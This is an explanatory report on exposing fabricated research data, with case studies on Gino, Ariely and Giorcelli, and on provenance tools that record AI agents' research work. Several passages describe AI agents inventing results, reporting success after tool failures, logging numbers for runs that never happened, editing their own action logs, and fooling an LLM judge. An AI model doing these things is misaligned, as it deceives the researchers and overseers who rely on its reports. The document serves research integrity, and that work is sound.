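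Public false alarms can do harm. After someone posted statcheck reports on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, the German Psychological Society objected. *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016), by the person behind the reports, acknowledges that the program sometimes makes mistakes and says the articles were being rescanned with a newer version.

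### Possible numbers and actual numbers

A paper can pass all of these tests even if nobody ran the experiment. Someone could write a short program that invents 28 people, draws a random answer for each and calculates the statistics. The results would pass GRIM and GRIMMER because they are the mean and standard deviation of 28 whole numbers. SPRITE would find a solution, since at least one exists. The p-values would match their test statistics, and simulated patients assigned to groups at random would usually pass Carlisle's test. A similar program could fake an accuracy by marking each of 500 pictures as correct with a probability of 87%.

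People who make up numbers by hand are more likely to get caught, because they have to keep all the statistics consistent themselves. An AI agent that can run code can use it to keep them consistent, so these tests are better at finding careless errors in agent-written papers than deliberate fabrication.

These tests can miss much of the false data in clinical trials. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to one journal and found false data in 73. In 84% of those 73, the baseline table had a combined p-value above 0.01, so a journal that queried only trials below that threshold would have missed them. Carlisle caught a few from the manuscript alone. One trial reported 32 percentages, each corresponding to an even number of patients. Each number was possible, but if odd and even were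 equally likely, the chance of all 32 being even would be about 1 in 4 billion.

Carlisle found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patients' data, and in only 2% of the rest. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of having spreadsheets, because at first he asked for them only when he was already suspicious, and he relied partly on his own judgement to decide what was false. In 2019 the journal began routinely requesting spreadsheets for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most papers. The share of all submitted trials in which he found false data then rose from 4% to 29%. A typical paper contained ten means with their standard deviations for him to check, while a typical spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells.

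## Fabrication cases exposed by raw data and file metadata

Carlisle found false data far more often when he had a trial's spreadsheet as well as the paper. A data file lets an investigator examine individual values. It usually also contains metadata, such as when somebody last saved the file and under which user name. The values and the metadata can both help show whether somebody really measured or collected the data.

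Evidence that data are false comes mainly from odd traces that a change leaves in the file, earlier copies that other people kept, and the absence of records that should exist. Recent cases from psychology and economics include all three kinds of evidence. In some of these cases the accused person denies wrongdoing, and in others nobody has established who changed the data.

### Rows out of order

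In 2012, five researchers reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. In the first of three studies, 101 people had five minutes to solve 20 maths puzzles. They counted their correct answers, threw the worksheet away and reported their earnings, at a dollar per puzzle, on a mock tax form. They signed the form at the top, at the bottom or not at all. Each worksheet had its own identifier, so the experimenters could find out who had exaggerated. According to the paper, 79% of those who signed at the bottom exaggerated, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top.

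The data went online in 2020. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who run the research blog Data Colada, found that the file was sorted by group and then by participant number, except that one participant appeared twice and six others were out of sequence (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*). They know of no way to sort the data that gives this order. These eight rows also strongly favoured the hypothesis. For one outcome they gave t(6) = 21.92, when anything above about 2.4 would count as significant.

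The spreadsheet also contained formulas. An Excel file is a bundle of smaller files, and one of these, calcChain, lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata* explains that Excel maintains this list to calculate efficiently. According to Uri and colleagues, a formula keeps its old place in the list when someone moves its row. Participant 7, for example, was in the group that signed at the bottom, but the formula for that row was listed between those of participants 3 and 10, who were both in the group that signed nothing. This suggests that someone moved participant 7 from one group to the other. Most of the other misplaced rows also seemed to have moved between groups. One was hard to interpret, and another had apparently moved within its own group, which couldn't have changed the result.

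Francesca Gino, later a professor at Harvard Business School, was the only author involved in collecting and analysing these data. In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, she replied that the bloggers had "completely misrepresented" calcChain and that she had read Microsoft's documentation and run her own tests. Excel keeps calcChain for its own calculations, so the list records edits only incidentally, if at all.

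The third study in the same paper used data from an insurance company. Campbell, in *Lying about Lying*, quotes Data Colada's observation that the starting data for customers' first cars appeared in two fonts. Dan Ariely, a behavioural scientist now at Duke University, had supervised this study. Emails and file metadata show that the false data reached his co-authors from his computer, but Uri and colleagues say that they don't know for sure who fabricated them. Such metadata can identify the computer a file came from, but not the person who made up the numbers. *A scandal in Tedhemia* (2021) reports that four of the authors accepted the evidence of fraud, including Ariely, who wrote that he agreed with the conclusions. PNAS later retracted the paper.

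### Thirteen final grades

Ariely also wrote an influential 2002 paper on procrastination with Klaus Wertenbroch. In one study, students in two sections of a course each wrote three short papers. One section had a deadline every four weeks, and students in the other set their own. The paper reported that, among the students who set their own deadlines, those who spread them out got better grades.

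Ariely's email account had sent the data to a graduate student, Kyle Hyndman, in 2006. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, reproduced the published results from this spreadsheet and then tried to work out how the teacher had calculated the final grades. In the section with fixed deadlines, every grade followed the same rule:

final grade = (papers + B-points + project + exam + 100) / 5

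The spreadsheet doesn't explain the B-points component, and the 100 is the full participation mark that everyone received. In the other section, the rule matched the grades of 36 of 49 students. The remaining 13 grades differed from the rule's result by whole numbers, from 20 points below it to 10 points above. Twelve of these differences favoured the claim about spreading out deadlines, and without the changes the data don't support it.

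Teachers sometimes adjust grades for good reasons, so the 13 exceptions were suspicious but not conclusive. However, a 2001 draft of the paper was still on the website of INSEAD, Wertenbroch's business school. The draft didn't contain the claim about spreading out deadlines. Its comparison of the two sections gave t(95) = 2.92, which is exactly the result from the recalculated grades. The published paper has t(97) = 3.03, which is the result from the grades in the spreadsheet. (The degrees of freedom differ because two students have no component grades to recalculate from.) Somebody must have changed the grades after the authors wrote the draft. Wertenbroch still had the journal's 2001 reviews, in which a reviewer had asked for the comparison that the changed grades supported.

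The paper's other main study, in which sixty people proofread three texts under different deadlines, looked worse. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) found in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that 18 of the 20 people with a single final deadline had a "twin" exactly ten places away in the list who had made the same number of corrections on each text. People who liked the task more did not find it more interesting. Participants also estimated how many minutes they had spent on each text. Only 11.7% of their estimates were round numbers, about what chance would produce, compared with 85% when Hyndman and Alberto Bisin repeated the experiment.

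The files Hyndman received reproduce the published means, which is hard to reconcile with Ariely's 2024 argument that they might not be the actual data. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) wrote that neither his records nor his memory could answer the questions about the experiments. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that he later said in a video that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he wasn't sure how this had happened. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found the evidence of tampering convincing and asked for a retraction. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026.

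### Copies that other people kept

In Gino's case, too, older copies were better evidence than traces inside the file. Her 2023 lawsuit against Harvard has made many documents public. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) summarises a report by Julian Ackert, a forensic analyst hired by Harvard. On Friday 16 July 2010, a research assistant emailed Gino the finished data from the puzzle study, with 98 participants. Gino saved the file on Saturday evening. Less than 22 hours later, she emailed her co-authors results from a version with 101 participants and many changed values. Nine days later, the assistant sent her the same data again, still without the changes, so the assistant is unlikely to have made them.

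Data Colada also compared the assistant's file with the published data. Many of the published values differed from the file in the direction that supported the hypothesis. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, reported that Harvard told PNAS the study was "invalid due to alteration of the data".

Qualtrics, an online survey company, held the older copy of the data for a study that Gino and two colleagues published in 2020. In the study, 599 people wrote about their hopes, their duties or what they had done the day before. They then read about a professional networking event and rated how it made them feel on seven scales, such as "dirty" and "impure". The researchers expected the highest ratings from people who had written about duties and the lowest from those who had written about hopes. The data that Gino posted online supported this prediction, but the data in her Qualtrics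 account did not.

Before seeing the Qualtrics data, Data Colada suspected that somebody had raised the ratings in the duties group, because unusually few people there had answered 1 on all seven scales and unusually many had answered all 2s or all 3s. *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) shows that the posted data differ from the Qualtrics data in just this way. In that group, 58 people had all 1s in the Qualtrics data and all 2s in the posted data, and another 18 had gone from all 1s to all 3s. Altogether 168 rows differed, 104 of them in these seven ratings.

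Gino suggested that a research assistant might have made honest mistakes, or that someone with access to her account might have changed the Qualtrics data after publication. Simmons tested the second idea using a column where participants described their feelings in their own words. One participant who wrote "dirty" had answered 7 on every scale in the Qualtrics data but 1 in the posted data. Across the 104 changed rows, negative words went with high ratings in the Qualtrics data and low ratings in the posted data. An intruder who changed the Qualtrics data would therefore have had to turn nonsensical answers into sensible ones. Simmons was not neutral, since Gino was suing him for defamation at the time (a court has since dismissed that case), but he posted the data and code so others could repeat the comparison.

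The bloggers have since published a similar comparison for a 2011 study in which teams folded T-shirts. In *Data Falsificada #5*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2026) found that the T-shirt counts for 29 of 159 participants differed between Gino's file and an earlier file from a research assistant. The assistant said some of the early counts might have needed correcting, but Joe and colleagues expect such corrections to be small and random, and think they fall far short of explaining the differences.

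### A disputed date

In October 2023, Gino wrote on her website that Harvard had used the wrong data file for the puzzle study. She said she had found the correct file and that it matched the published results. The file catalogue on her laptop dated it 17 July 2010, the day she first saved the assistant's data. If that date is right, the file already contained the unusual values before she had much time to change anything. Harvard says she fabricated the file.

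Ackert's report compares the two dates a Mac stores for an Excel file, one inside the file and one in the computer's catalogue. Saving the file updates both dates, while copying it updates only the catalogue date. The catalogue date can therefore be later than the date inside the file, but it shouldn't be earlier. For this file, the date inside was 23 September 2023, 13 years after the catalogue date, and Ackert concluded that someone had backdated the file by hand.

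The laptop's log of actions also shows that on that September day, somebody opened the laptop, plugged in a USB drive a minute later, and 18 seconds after that copied the file from the drive over another file with the same name. A copy of the whole laptop that Harvard made in 2021 still contained a file with that name in the same folder, but with different contents.

Gino denies all of this in a sworn statement. She says the file is genuine, that she found it around the summer of 2023 among materials from her old office, and that neither she nor anyone acting for her backdated it. A date alone would be poor evidence for either side, because people who control a computer can change the dates on its files. Ackert's case is stronger because it combines several records, including a copy of the laptop that Harvard already had two years before the disputed file appeared, though it is still the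 work of one side's expert.

No court has decided whether Gino fabricated data. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and journals have retracted the four papers in Data Colada's original complaint. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims but stressed that the ruling did not determine whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino wants to revive one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). She also says that Harvard's finding on the 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files that Harvard's own expert disagreed with. Harvard's counterclaim, alleging that she gave it a falsified dataset, is still pending.

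### Missing archive records

Other researchers can check a historical study by visiting the archive, even though no survey company or research assistant has a spare copy of the data. In 2019, Michela Giorcelli, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a paper in the *American Economic Review* about a programme that trained Italian managers in the United States in the 1950s. It reported that productivity gains lasted longer at firms that sent managers than at firms that only bought American machines. According to the paper, the programme covered just five Italian provinces and 1,275 managers went on study trips.

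Cantoni (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, checked these claims against other histories and the archives that the paper cited. He found that the programme was substantially smaller than claimed, and he saw no sign that it was limited to certain provinces. He also could not locate the records of the participating firms and managers, though this was not conclusive because archives lose and move documents.

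Giorcelli responded with images of documents from the 1950s. Several had features of digital typesetting, and the letters in one matched a computer font. This is good evidence that the images are not simply photographs of old pages, but it doesn't show who made them. The journal had begun investigating in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). It retracted the paper on 1 December 2026 because its editor had lost confidence in the results, according to Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026).

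In *Como fui enganado por Michela Giorcelli*, Monasterio (2026) recalls publicly praising the paper as magnificent, and argues that AI models that recheck published papers would not have caught the problem, because the data and code could be available and reproducible without raising any warning. Finding it took someone who knew the archives well enough to become suspicious and check them.

### Where better records would have helped

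Routine provenance would probably have been most useful for the 13 grades. A notebook like Penkov and Shen's would have labelled as manual any final grade that somebody typed over the formula. To avoid that label, whoever changed the grades would have had to change the component marks too. A co-author with access to such a record could have found the problem in 2002 instead of 24 years later.

If the analysis of the networking data had started from the Qualtrics file and recorded that file's hash, the altered version that was posted could not have passed for the original. Before they knew what was in the Qualtrics files, Uri and colleagues pointed out that the files could also clear Gino if the suspicions were wrong. For the puzzle study, a hash of the assistant's file, held by someone else since July 2010, would have quickly shown which version came first. Someone could still have changed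 the data before anyone made the hash, but here the assistant's email had already preserved the contents.

The insurance data are a harder case because they were already false when Ariely's co-authors received them. A perfect record of the co-authors' work would trace the data only as far back as his email. To check the data, they would have needed a copy directly from the insurance company. For the Italian study, software could have traced every number to a spreadsheet row, but only the archive could show whether the row described a real firm. Photographs and exact archive references for each record would have let other researchers check a sample much sooner.

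### Inventing the raw data first

Most of these investigations succeeded because a change in one place did not match something elsewhere, such as the component grades, the participants' own words or an assistant's email. A more careful fabricator would falsify the raw data itself, for example by filling in a survey several hundred times, or writing a program to do so, before downloading the answers. The survey company's record would then contain the same false answers as the published file. The hashes would match, the analysis would run without errors, and every number in the paper would trace back to the original responses.

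Fabricated data might also look natural. The proofreading data were suspicious partly because people gave too few round numbers and because answers that should have been correlated weren't. Someone who knows these signs can avoid them, and a language model can easily write a plausible comment to match each invented rating. Solved cases are a poor guide to how often fabrication happens, since they mostly involve people who made mistakes.

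Evidence against such a fabricator has to come from outside the data, for example from payments to participants, laboratory bookings, or the firm that supposedly ran the survey. An experiment that runs entirely on a computer may leave few such traces unless a system outside the researcher's or AI agent's control records the run.

A failed replication can cast doubt on fabricated data even when the files show no sign of fabrication, but honest results sometimes fail to replicate too. Hyndman and Bisin (2026), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, found that changing the deadlines made almost no difference to performance. Simine Vazire, the editor of *Psychological Science*, told Retraction Watch that this result alone did not justify considering a retraction or an investigation. The journal retracted the original paper only after Data Colada analysed the spreadsheets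 that Hyndman received in 2006, and a more careful fabricator would have left much less evidence in them.

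## Recording how each result was produced

The investigators who exposed false data in psychology and economics had to piece together each file's history from old emails and metadata. When an experiment runs on a computer, software can record that history as the work happens. An ordinary log holds only part of it. In the classifier example, the log of the third training run contains that run's accuracy, but it doesn't show that a script later averaged this value with four others to get 87.3%. Provenance also includes the links between runs and files, so a reader can trace 87.3% back to the test pictures.

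### Entities, activities and agents

PROV is the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard format for provenance. In W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a provenance record consists of three types of object and the relations between them. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as one version of a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, so a run is an activity. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. Both an AI agent and the student who started the run can be agents in this sense.

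The relations have names in the past tense because they describe what happened. For the 87.3% figure, the main ones would be:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| The figure 87.3% | wasGeneratedBy | The averaging run |
| The averaging run | used | The averaging script and five result files |
| The figure 87.3% | wasDerivedFrom | The five result files |
| The third result file | wasGeneratedBy | The third training run |
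| The third training run | used | The training code, its settings (including the seed), the training pictures and the test set |
| The third training run | wasAssociatedWith | The researcher who started it |

The other four training runs have the same relations as the third. Every arrow in the graph points back in time, so a reader who doubts the figure can follow the arrows to its sources. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) has a similar example, in which a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She follows the provenance record from the chart to a step that grouped the data by region, and then to a government dataset.

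If someone edits a file, the new version is a new entity. Suppose the team corrected some wrong labels in the test set after the third training run. The graph would show that the five runs used two versions of the test set, which a reader couldn't tell from the average alone.

Derivation is harder to record than use. Suppose the averaging script also opened the baseline's results to print them on the screen for comparison. The run used that file and generated 87.3%, but the figure doesn't depend on that file. W3C compares this to a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. PROV has no rule for deciding when one thing derives from another, so whoever writes the record has to decide. PROV is also only a format, so a record can be valid PROV and still falsely state that a run used a file.

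### The plan and the run

Readers can easily mistake a plan for an experiment for a record of it. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prospective provenance, the planned steps, from retrospective provenance, which covers what ran, with which settings, and whether it succeeded. If the team's settings file lists five seeds but two of the runs crash, only the retrospective record shows that there are three results.

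A paper can misdescribe its method when its author writes from the plan rather than from a record of the run. This could explain why a paper that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found reported more training epochs than were logged. PROV can store the plan as a separate entity, linked to the run that was supposed to follow it, so a program can compare the two. AI agents often have no complete plan to store, because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last one.

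### Workflow systems and packages

A workflow system is software that runs a series of programs and passes files between them. Because it starts every step itself, it can record the inputs, outputs and settings without extra work from the researcher. AiiDA, a system used mainly in materials science, records how calculations depend on each other and the logic used to run them, as Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*.

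A workflow system doesn't record what happens outside it. If somebody exports the five accuracies to a spreadsheet, deletes one and averages the rest, the record ends at the export. Luthra and colleagues add that such systems mostly leave out the reasons for a decision and who was responsible. They kept every message between the participants in their X-ray experiments, which a scientist ran with a team of AI agents. Language models then reconstructed who had proposed, approved or corrected each action, and linked ideas to decisions, code changes and results. About half of all decisions drew on another participant's input, which a list of executed commands would not have shown.

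Different workflow systems store their records in different ways, so a record from one may be hard to read without it. Workflow Run RO-Crate is a common format for packing the record together with the data and code. Each package is a folder with a metadata file that lists the contents and how they are related. Leo and colleagues define three levels of detail:

- A Process Run Crate describes one or more programs, even if a person ran them by hand. In their example, someone extracts the first ten lines of a file with one command and sorts them with another. The output of one command is the input of the other, which connects the two.
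- A Workflow Run Crate describes a whole workflow as a single step.
- A Provenance Run Crate adds the individual steps and the intermediate files.

The difference matters for an average. In a Workflow Run Crate, a reader might see the input pictures and the final 87.3%, but not the five accuracies that were averaged.

Leo and colleagues kept the number of mandatory items small so that developers would adopt the format, and six workflow systems had adopted it by the time of their paper. However, this means a package can follow the rules and still contain rather little. A package can also be only as complete as the record the workflow system made, because packing doesn't capture anything new. If a package has enough detail, software can use it to run the work again, as Leo and colleagues did for a workflow that annotates tissue images. They caution that rerunning won't always be possible, partly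 because it depends on how clearly the workflow language matches each input to its place in the workflow.

### Experiment trackers

Machine-learning researchers often use an experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, instead of a workflow system. They add a few lines to their training code, and the tracker stores the settings, results and files that the code sends it. Trackers also collect some information automatically. The current documentation from MLflow and Weights & Biases' *Overview* differ in how much:

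| Information | MLflow with automatic logging | Weights & Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Yes, for supported libraries | Only if the code sends them |
| Accuracy and other results | A preselected set for each library | Only if the code sends them |
| Dataset | For some libraries | Only if the code sends it |
| Code version | Yes | Yes, but perhaps only with Code Saving on |
| Versions of software libraries | Yes | With Code Saving on |

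Code Saving is an account setting. The *Overview* lists the code version among the things that need it, but Weights & Biases' *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* describes the collection as automatic, so users should check whether their own runs include it. A tracker identifies the code by its latest commit, which is the last version somebody deliberately saved in Git, the usual system for keeping versions of code. If a researcher changed a line after that commit and then started a run, the commit would point to the wrong code. With Code Saving on, Weights & Biases also stores the uncommitted changes.

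MLflow's automatic logging has gaps that users could easily overlook. For PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, it works only with the PyTorch Lightning add-on, and even then it leaves out some settings that the researcher did not choose explicitly. For scikit-learn, another machine learning library, the score it records when a model is trained is calculated on the training data. A team that published this score as test accuracy would be reporting performance on examples the model had already seen.

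Neither tracker is designed to record some of the most important steps. According to *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), such tools are not built to record how researchers cleaned the data or which features they selected. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that scientific work also needs a record of the relationships between inputs, transformations and outputs. In the classifier example, a tracker may have a record of all five training runs but not of the script that averaged their results.

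Trackers can be connected to PROV. In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) describe MLflow2PROV, which combines MLflow's records with the code history from Git. Their own tool, yProv4ML, has logging commands similar to MLflow's but writes a PROV file. They think researchers neglect provenance because it takes work to set up and the benefits come later, if at all.

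### Why a tracked number can still be wrong

A tracker stores whatever number the code sends, whether or not anybody measured it. An example in MLflow's documentation logs a result called "quality" in each of three rounds of training and calculates it as twice the round number. The tracker stores 0, 2 and 4, although there is no model to measure.

An AI agent that ran out of time could log 0.884 in the same way for a seed it never trained. The tracker would give this number a run identifier and a timestamp, so it would look better documented than a number in a spreadsheet. The record would still help an investigator who read the saved code, because the code would contain the typed value and no training.

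An honestly reported number can still be ambiguous. Suppose the code logs test accuracy after every epoch, and it peaks at 88.1% before ending at 87.2%. A paper could report either figure and match a stored value, though 88.1% would be too optimistic if the team used the test set to pick the best epoch. Weights & Biases shows the last value in its summary by default but can be set to show the best. A program that requests a run's results from MLflow on Databricks, a company that hosts the software, gets only the latest value of each metric, or the highest if several share the latest timestamp.

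A tracker's main limitation is that it has no copy of the paper to compare with its records. The team could store all five runs perfectly, mistype the mean as 88.4% in the paper and get no warning. Workflow systems and RO-Crate packages have the same limitation. They make a number much easier to check, but a person or another program still has to check it.

### Watching the agent work

Some tools record which files a program opens and which software libraries it loads as it runs, so the record doesn't depend on the program or its author listing them. Two older examples are noWorkflow, which works on Python scripts, and ReproZip, which also packs a program with everything it needs to run on another computer. The records don't show what the numbers in the files mean, or which of them affected the result.

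In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to an AI agent. K-Dense BYOK ("bring your own keys") is a free research assistant that runs on the researcher's own computer, with a language model they choose. The agent keeps a notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The application separately logs the agent's actions, and the agent has no tool for writing to this log. Brueckner and colleagues reason that a record the agent could write would not be evidence about the agent.

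Each action adds a line to the log with the tool, its inputs, the time, the run and the language model. The line also lists the files the action read or wrote, with their hashes. Identifying these files is simple when the agent uses a tool to edit a named file, but harder when it runs a script, because the application can't directly monitor what the script does. The application therefore compares the working folder before and after the command, and hashes any files whose size or modification time has changed.

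The application labels every link between an action and a file according to the evidence for it:

- *Observed* means that the tool named the file, or that the comparison showed a change that no neighbouring action could have caused.
- *Inferred* means that the comparison showed a change, but a neighbouring action might have caused it.
- *Declared* means that only the language model asserted the link. The application never upgrades this label.

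Suppose the agent runs the averaging script and a new file containing 87.3 appears. The log can show that this command produced the file. But comparing the folder before and after the run reveals only what changed, not what the script read, so the comparison can't by itself show that the average came from the five result files. In PROV's terms, the comparison provides good evidence for *wasGeneratedBy* and much less for *used*. A tool like ReproZip, which traces the files a program opens, would provide some of the missing evidence.

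The hashes also help detect results that changed after somebody wrote about them. If the agent describes a figure in its notebook, then fixes a bug and redraws the figure, the old description now points to the new figure. The application marks each cited file as current, stale or unverified, so the researcher can see that the description may no longer apply. The label reflects only whether the file has changed, so a file can be marked current even if its description was wrong from the start.

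### What K-Dense BYOK does not record

The application compares at most 20,000 files at a time and records at most 200 file links for each action. It doesn't hash files larger than 512 megabytes, a size that many trained models exceed. When it reaches a limit, it marks the action so a reader knows that something is missing.

Other gaps don't show up in the log. If a script rewrites a file without changing its size or modification time, the application doesn't detect the change. If a very quick command finishes before the first survey of the folder is complete, the command's changes may not be recorded. The log also omits work on rented remote computers, where an agent would probably run its largest experiments.

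Brueckner and colleagues consider the missing software environment the most important gap. The log doesn't record seeds or the versions of Python and the libraries. For the classifier, a reader could learn which script wrote a given accuracy, but not which seed produced it or which software to install to reproduce it.

In the company's own comparison on 20 research tasks, all 20 sets of files from K-Dense BYOK included a record of the software environment, and none from two rival platforms did. The gap remains, because the agent wrote those records itself, outside the observed log. The comparison also covered only the files each platform delivered. According to its documentation, one rival, Anthropic's Claude Science, keeps a record of the environment inside the application, but that record was not in the files a colleague would receive.

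The separation between the agent and its log may also be weaker than it sounds. The log is a plain text file in the project folder, and the agent can run commands with the same permissions as the researcher. The agent has no tool made for editing the log, but an ordinary command could presumably do it. Protecting the log from such edits requires other methods, such as hash chains or storage the agent can't reach.

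### Citing the source of a value in DREAMS

DREAMS, an AI system that runs simulations of materials, also compares its agent's values with the record. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes an early version that invented final results and inputs, did calculations without a tool, reported success when a tool had reported failure, and reused old values that no longer applied.

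In the version under development, the agent must give a reason for every setting each time it uses a tool. The system stores the tool's result with the settings, the reasons for them, links to the earlier results it came from, and a unique reference. Only a tool call can create such an entry.

A person can mark a setting as sensitive if it strongly affects the answer. One example is the energy cutoff, which determines how much fine detail a simulation includes. Researchers usually choose it with a convergence test, raising the cutoff until the answer stops changing. When the agent sets the cutoff for its main calculation, it has to cite the test that supplied the value. The software then checks that the cited result exists and that the two values match. If the test gave 60 and the agent enters 50, the check fails.

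An agent can pass both checks and still be wrong. It might cite a real result with the right value but the wrong meaning, such as by using an energy-cutoff test to justify a different setting that happens to have the same value. Comparing numbers can't detect this misattribution. The agent could also enter an invented number into a calculator tool, which would return it as a genuine tool result with a valid reference.

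DREAMS therefore has a second language model judge whether each source makes sense. It also requires a reference for every number in the final report, and a supervisor specifies in advance which results the report must include, so the agent can't leave out an inconvenient one unnoticed. In one run, the judge accounted for about 10% of all the text the models processed, a modest amount of extra processing if it catches serious errors.

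The developers tested five models as judges on 62 legitimate cases and 83 convincing fakes:

| Judge | Fakes approved (of 83) | Legitimate cases flagged (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 8 |

These are good results, but they probably overstate how well the judge would do on new work. The developers wrote the fakes themselves and used the same cases to improve the judge's instructions. They also corrected test cases when a disagreement turned out to come from an error in the test, which is reasonable but makes the final scores less independent. An agent under pressure to produce a good result might find a kind of deception that the developers hadn't thought to include.

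## Write-ups built from the record

An experiment tracker can't catch a typing error in the paper. Authors can avoid such errors by writing a placeholder for each result and having a program insert the value from the record. Every inserted number has a binding, because the program needs one to find the value.

### Inserting numbers instead of typing them

Sweave, a tool from 2002, lets authors combine text with code in the statistical language R. Newer tools such as knitr for R and Jupyter for Python work in a similar way, according to *Reproducible Science with LaTeX* (2020). Building the resulting dynamic document runs the code and puts the results into the text.

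In the classifier example, the team would replace the figure 87.3 in the source file with an instruction to average the five results. Suppose they then fix a bug, repeat the third run and get 87.7% instead of 87.2%. The next time they build the paper, the abstract, results and conclusion will all have 87.4%.

Training five classifiers can take days, and authors can use macros to avoid repeating it each time they edit the paper. A macro is a short name that LaTeX, a typesetting system popular with computer scientists, replaces with other text. The analysis script writes a file with one macro for each result, and the authors use these names in the paper instead of typing the numbers. AI agents do this too. One agent's log from Lee and colleagues' benchmark includes a script that compares the macros in a file called numbers.tex with the results of a repeated analysis.

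A macro file shows which value goes where, but not how the value was produced. *Reproducible data citations for computational research* (Schulz, 2018) proposed adding that information to web-based papers. Each number in the text points to a result file, and a separate list names the function and inputs that produced the file. An input can be the result of an earlier function, so a reader can trace the number back to the original data. The method requires functions that always return the same output for the same input, which rules out training with an uncontrolled seed.

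Some projects can rebuild the paper with a single command. *Gammapy* (2023), a paper on gamma-ray astronomy software, does this with the tool showyourwork, and almost every figure links to the script that drew it. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had an AI agent provide one program that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model. A reviewer agent from another company's model family then ran the program on a copy of the project. In five consecutive studies, the reviewer recomputed every first draft and still found problems of interpretation for the first agent to fix.

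Nguyen and Bagci tested insertion. In one mode of their software, the agent writes a placeholder instead of a number, and the software fills in the rounded result of the corresponding code. They planted 138 errors in 24 agent-written papers and had an agent revise each paper once. About three errors per paper survived with no check, and none survived with insertion.

Automatic warnings after each edit worked as well as insertion. The test was favourable, because every planted error was in a number that already had correct code behind it. Agents added 10 to 13 new numbers per paper when they had to provide code for each one, and about 31 when they didn't. Nguyen and Bagci consider this a good trade, but the requirement could also discourage an agent from reporting something useful.

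### Links from the text to the code

Inserting numbers from the record helps the author more than the reader, who sees an ordinary number in the finished paper. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called data-to-paper that keeps the links to the record visible. It used ChatGPT models to analyse a dataset and write a paper about it in 17 steps.

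Before the model writes the results section, the software gives every number in the analysis output its own label. The model must attach the matching label to each number it writes, and a non-AI program checks the labels. For a number that isn't in the output, such as the difference between two accuracies, the model must write a formula with labelled inputs and an explanation, and the software calculates the result. If a value is missing, the model must write "[unknown]", which stops the whole project but gives the model an alternative to inventing one.

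A reader who doubts a lead of 0.3 points could click on it and reach a note with the formula, 87.3 − 87.0. Links from the note would lead to the table with both values, then to the output file the table came from, and then to the lines of code that wrote the file.

Ifargan and colleagues checked papers by hand and found serious errors in about 10 to 20% of those with simple research goals. With a broad goal that required comparing many models, 90% of attempts failed, although two or three short comments from a person were enough to produce accurate papers. They measured these rates before they added the links, so they don't show how well linking works. But links would not have prevented the worst errors in the first ten papers. In one paper, the analysis was correct, but the model's conclusions went beyond it. In another, the analysis was wrong, and links would have traced its numbers to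 the faulty code.

### The Chain-of-Evidence standard and ScientistOne

Papers contain many claims besides numbers. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, proposed a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must have a recorded path back to its evidence. They distinguish four types:

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | An earlier paper found that the order of examples matters | The paper exists and contains this finding |
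| Numerical | The new method reaches 87.3% | A recorded output with this value |
| Methodological | The team trained with five seeds | Code that does this |
| Conclusion | The new method beats the baseline | Other supported claims, and reasoning that connects them |

The types need different evidence because a citation can support background information but can't validate a new experimental result, as *Paper Pilot* (2026) points out in its design for another writing system.

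ScientistOne, a research system from Google Cloud, applies the standard while it writes. It first collects papers from a scholarly database, then tries out solutions to a problem and records their scores. The writing has six steps:

1. A language model drafts an outline of the argument in which every factual claim has an evidence tag. The tag might give a line in the experiment log, a score file or a cited paper.
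2. A program checks the tags by fixed rules. Every file they mention must exist, the headline score must match that of the best run, and the scores of competing methods must have a source or the label "estimated".
3. A second call to the language model looks for problems that fixed rules can't detect, such as contradictions, exaggerated claims and unfair comparisons.
4. The model rewrites the outline to fix both sets of problems. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to two rounds, and the system gives up if too few claims have support.
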